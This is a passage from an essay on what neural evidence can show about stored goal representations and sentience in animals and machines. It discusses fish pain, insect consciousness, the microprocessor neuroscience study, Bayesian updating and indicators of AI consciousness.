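The best argument for requiring neural evidence is that nervous systems have an organisation of their own to maintain. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* adopts Barandiaran and Moreno's criterion that cognition begins when neural activity is regulated mainly by the preservation of its own organisation. A bacterium's corrections serve its metabolism, while an animal's habits also maintain a pattern of neural activity that could break down even if its body stayed healthy.

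However, the article widens the criterion to anything functionally equivalent to neural activity, and then applies it to a computer model of a tube-shaped animal. The animal's skin is a sheet of excitable cells that send chemical signals to their neighbours. These cells coordinated activity across the whole body without senses or special wiring. If the skin meets the criterion, neurons are not required.

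The model comes from work on the *skin-brain thesis*, which holds that nervous systems first evolved to coordinate muscles and only later to process information from the senses. If so, the earliest neurons may have done little more than make muscles contract in the right order, and having neurons would not guarantee a stored target either.

The biologist Brian Key makes the best case for inferring function from brain structure. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), he argues that structure determines function. In all vertebrates, for example, turning toward something seen depends on a layered part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, so someone who finds a tectum in an unfamiliar vertebrate can reasonably guess what it does. In *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016), Key adds that in mice, primates and songbirds, areas that control the voice send a copy of their commands to areas that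 process sound, and that these similar circuits seem to have similar functions in all three.

This reasoning works better when a structure is present than when it is absent. Insects, for example, have no optic tectum but still turn toward things they see.

Looking for a mechanism in the nervous system does not assume that neurons are special. The comparison loop and the steady-push loop can respond identically to disturbances, so an investigator has to examine or change their internal states to tell them apart. Researchers did the same with the artificial network that plays Sokoban.

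Functionalists reply that a stored target is defined by the job it does, whatever it is made of, so it could be the position of a metal contact or a number in a chip. This is a strong objection to requiring neurons, because anyone who says that only neurons will do has to explain what they do that nothing else could, and that job then becomes the real criterion. Functionalists can still treat neurons as evidence of a stored target. They also need recordings and interventions as much as anyone, to find out which part does which job.

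### What each kind of evidence establishes

For someone who wants to know whether an animal has a stored target, the kinds of neural evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Having neurons | The animal can send fast signals between distant cells | Whether it controls anything |
| Resemblance to a known brain region | A likely function | Whether the region has that function in this animal |
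| A wiring diagram | Which cells can influence which others directly | What the cells are doing at any moment |
| Recorded activity | What an internal state varies with | Whether the state affects behaviour |
| Intervention on that activity | That the state affects behaviour, and in what way | Whether the animal compares the state with a measurement, and whether it normally uses it |

The order is not absolute, since a crude intervention can be less informative than a good recording. The case for the fly's goal signal is strong because researchers combined recordings, interventions and a wiring diagram.

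A map of an animal's neural wiring leaves out some of what affects its motivation, as the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* illustrates. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons. Such a map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals released elsewhere alter it. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, mention that food cues motivate the worm less once it has eaten. Its wiring is presumably much the same before and after the meal, so a map could not show this change.

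In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 chip. It has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced every connection and built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

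An earlier analysis of part of the wiring sorted the transistors into several apparent types, including one that stores data. The sorting was correct in a limited sense, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not come close to explaining how the chip works.

Jonas and Kording then removed single transistors and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Each of these transistors performs some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the other games don't use during startup, so a researcher would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong failed without it.

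Recordings from the chip were misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a cell in the visual system might respond to light. Jonas and Kording display five of these transistors, and none is directly related to that pixel's brightness. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors did better. It picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real parts of the chip's operation, but it did not reveal how the chip processes information.

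Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Brains differ from processors in many ways, and the researchers simulated only the start of each game. They also say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They don't dismiss wiring diagrams, since they needed one to simulate the chip.

They also wanted to understand the whole chip, which is much harder than finding out whether one state determines where an animal goes. For that narrower question, removing a part is a poor substitute for changing its state. Suppose somebody who has never seen a thermostat takes one apart. The heating stops if she removes the power cable, the sensor or the contact behind the dial, so all three are necessary for keeping the room at 20 degrees. But if she moves the contact and the room settles at 24, which no change to the power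 cable could achieve, she has good evidence that the contact stores the target.

### Combining the evidence

An investigator can combine several findings by updating odds. Each finding multiplies the odds of a stored target by

probability of the finding if there is a stored target ÷ probability of the finding if there is not

Suppose she starts with odds of 1:4, or a probability of 20 per cent. She then learns that the animal corrects for disturbances, that it keeps heading for a target that somebody has removed, and that changing an internal state changes where it heads. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go as follows:

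| Finding | If there is a stored target | If there is not | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for disturbances | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.2:4 | 23% |
| Passes the absent-target test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.8:4 | 55% |
| Intervention succeeds | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 12:1 | 92% |

Self-correction alone raises the probability that a system has a stored target only from 20 to 23 per cent, because most systems without one would also correct themselves. A successful intervention raises it much more, because an intervention would rarely succeed in a system without a stored target.

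An unsuccessful intervention would be weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a successful one would be for it, because the investigator might have changed the wrong cells. The factor for a failure is 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, which would lower the probability from 55 to 39 per cent.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the findings are independent given whether there is a stored target, and they may not be. Suppose that a fifth of the systems without a stored target have a *stored push*, like the wound spring in a pull-back toy car. These systems all pass the absent-target test, because the push continues when nothing is there. They also pass the intervention test a quarter of the time, since changing the push can change the behaviour, just as winding the spring further makes the car go further. The other four-fifths never pass either test.

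Taken separately, the two tests still have factors of 4 and 10. But once an animal has passed the absent-target test, the only remaining alternative to a stored target is a stored push, which would let the intervention succeed with probability 0.25. The intervention's factor therefore falls from 10 to 0.50 ÷ 0.25, or 2. The final odds are 2.4:1 instead of 12:1, and the probability of a stored target is 71 per cent instead of 92. For stronger evidence, the investigator needs a test that an animal with only a stored push would fail, such as carrying it past its target to see whether it turns back.

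She could also count the same evidence twice. If she chose the animal because it corrects itself, her starting odds may already reflect that behaviour. If she raised those odds because its brain resembles a fly's, she should not multiply them again for the same resemblance.

The 92 per cent is the probability that the system stores a target, not that it has primitive cognition. Someone who holds that cognition requires self-maintenance could accept the calculation for a robot and still deny that the robot has cognition.

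### The argument from insect brains

The step to sentience needs a further premise, because a state can steer an animal without the animal feeling anything. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, offer such a premise. They argue that insects have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be an insect:

1. In vertebrates, connected structures in the midbrain support the capacity for experience by simulating the state of the moving animal.
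2. A unified representation of this kind, from the animal's own point of view, is sufficient for experience.
3. Structures in the insect brain do an analogous job.
4. Insects therefore have the capacity for experience too.

The argument relies on similar functions rather than similar anatomy. Barron and Klein accept that the structures involved differ greatly between vertebrates and insects.

Several critics denied that these functions are sufficient. The philosopher Sean Hermanson had earlier described the possibility that bees are "natural zombies", which do everything a conscious bee would do but have no awareness. Adamo, one of the critics, took Barron and Klein to be merely defining experience as a kind of integrated processing, which they deny in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016).

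Klein and Barron suggest in *Insect consciousness* (2016) that some of the resistance comes from Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining animal behaviour by "higher" psychological processes when "lower" ones would do. They object that this use of the rule assumes experience is a higher process, whereas they think it is ancient and widespread. This is a fair answer to anyone who relies on the rule alone, but it doesn't support the second premise.

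Their main support comes from brain damage in people. Damage to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, often changes what a person experiences, but damage to structures beneath it is much more likely to abolish experience. This shows that those structures are necessary for experience but not that they are sufficient, just as cutting a thermostat's power cable does not show that the cable sets the temperature.

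Hermanson also objected that an anaesthesia study that Barron and Klein cite found "minimal cortical activity" to be necessary for consciousness. Klein and Barron answer that there was very little activity outside one cortical region, and that people with damage to that region on both sides of the brain are probably still conscious. But their answer still allows for some cortical activity outside that region.

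They also clarify that their claim is only about the *capacity* for experience. Whether a brain realises that capacity may depend on many other structures. This makes the claim easier to defend but less interesting, because an insect could have the capacity without ever experiencing anything. Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who mostly support the argument, suggest that in mammals the cortex took over functions that deeper structures had performed in their ancestors. If so, we may learn little from studies of brain-damaged humans about animals that never had a cortex.

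### A revised theory and its exclusions

In 2025, Klein and Barron proposed a more specific account of the function that matters. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen while avoiding predators and saving enough energy to get home. To compare her options, her brain has to combine what she senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things. Klein and Barron call the system that puts all this into a common form a *phenomenal interface*, and they think it gives rise to experience.

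A simple weighted sum of nectar and pollen would not be enough to score the bee's trips. Suppose one trip yields 4 units of nectar, another yields 4 of pollen, and a third yields 2 of each. The mixed trip is the average of the other two, so any weighted sum gives it the average of their scores, which can never be higher than both, even when the colony needs some of each.

The theory gives goals a role in experience. In insects, the interface consists of the central complex, which includes the fly's goal signal and holds a heading toward a goal, and the mushroom bodies, which attach value to what the insect senses. A goal signal alone would therefore not be enough. It would also have to belong to a system in which things matter more or less to the animal, as food matters more to a hungry fly.

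Klein and Barron exclude slime moulds, pea plants and room-cleaning robots. They also exclude *C. elegans*, because its drives mostly work in parallel and inhibit each other instead of feeding into a common framework. They infer that the worm is limited to something like a weighted sum. This inference is doubtful, because when one drive shuts off a weaker one, the two are not being summed.

The theory is functionalist, but it requires a system to perform the function in a particular way, so a machine that solves the same problem differently need not be conscious. Klein and Barron leave open whether any artificial system has a phenomenal interface. They also acknowledge assuming from the start that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness. The theory therefore describes what insects and vertebrates may share, but it cannot persuade someone who rejects that assumption.

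Opponents of insect sentience also compare functions. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that the human cortex is important because it shows what kinds of computation produce experience, not because every conscious animal must have one. It finds the evidence for insect sentience underwhelming by that standard. Both sides therefore judge by function rather than material, but they disagree about which function matters. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence about emotion, attention and sleep in insects, but accepts that there can be no formal certainty that insects are conscious.

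### The argument about fish

In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2014) uses brain structure to argue for the opposite conclusion about fish, which he maintains do not feel pain. He begins by showing that their behaviour is weak evidence of pain. He points out that people with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a foot away from something harmful, though they feel nothing there. After researchers remove their forebrain, fish still flee from a net and escape an electric shock, and many can learn to avoid the shock, although more slowly.

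Key cites an experiment on rats as evidence that they feel pain in the forebrain. When researchers inject an irritant into a rat's paw, the rat shakes and licks the paw, and morphine reduces this behaviour. Rats whose forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem also shake and lick the paw, but morphine does not reduce the behaviour in them. Key infers that the shaking and licking do not require pain, and that morphine works partly by acting on the forebrain.

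Key then lists features of the mammalian cortex that he thinks are necessary, but not sufficient, for pain: separate sensory regions, orderly maps of the body, layers, repeated columns of cells, and strong connections within and between regions. An animal must have these or "their functionally analogous counterparts". He includes birds because distinct regions of their forebrain act like the layers of a cortex, but excludes fish because the corresponding part of their brain has no layers and seems to process sensory information diffusely.

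The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith answers Key most directly, arguing that pain may have different neural bases in different organisms. Segner (2016), in *Why babies do not feel pain*, similarly argues that the relation between structure and function is less straightforward than Key supposes. Merker (2016), in *Drawing the line on pain*, challenges the human evidence and accuses Key of committing too early to a cortex-centred view of consciousness.

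Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, argues that the same function can depend on different brain regions in different animals. Fish can swim without the front part of the brain, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates. Perhaps a lower region of the fish brain also produces pain. Key replies that the basic circuits for locomotion are much the same across vertebrates. A dog or cat with a severed spinal cord can still make stepping movements if a harness supports its weight. He asks his critics to identify the brainstem circuit that supposedly performs the cortex's function in fish.

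Asking for a specific circuit is reasonable, and an answer would advance the debate, but failing to name one does not show that none exists. Key also has a burden of proof, because he allows for functional counterparts to the layers and columns. To rule out pain in fish, he has to know what those structures contribute to pain and then show that nothing in a fish does the same. The experiments on fish without a forebrain do not help him do this, because they show that escape does not require a forebrain, not that an intact fish feels nothing when it escapes.

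Experts remain divided on whether fish feel pain. According to *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)*, a European Food Safety Authority panel concluded that some fish species have brain structures potentially capable of pain and fear. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a 2026 review, reports a range of views among its own authors, from strong scepticism to full acceptance of fish pain.

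### What a goal representation adds

In his reply to critics, Key also makes a point about goals that does not depend on his view of fish. One commentator, Paul Hart, had suggested that some biologists treat complex behaviour as proof of consciousness because consciousness seems central to complex behaviour in people. Key notes that complex behaviour in this sense is typically goal-directed, and cites studies suggesting that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. If they can, finding a goal representation in an animal does not show that the animal is conscious of the goal, let alone that it feels pain.

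Two frameworks for assessing sentience suggest what a goal representation might still contribute. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and assess precautions.

A goal representation does little to meet the first condition, because a thermostat's dial can store a target without anything feeling good or bad. It could help more with the second. If there were other reasons to think flies might be sentient, knowing what a fly was trying to reach would help show what might frustrate it.

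In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derive indicators of consciousness from scientific theories of consciousness. They adopt the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. A system meets their agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly to competing goals. It meets a related indicator, embodiment, if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control.

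The agency indicator requires learning and does not mention a stored target, so a thermostat, which has a target but learns nothing, fails it. The rats that pressed a lever less after their food became unpleasant do much better, because they learned from feedback. An internal state that represented each food and changed which one a rat worked for would be useful evidence that the rat was pursuing goals rather than merely repeating rewarded movements. Even then, the rat would meet only one indicator among several. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a 2025 article by many of the same researchers, keeps this general method and uses such indicators to adjust confidence that a system is conscious, not as proof.
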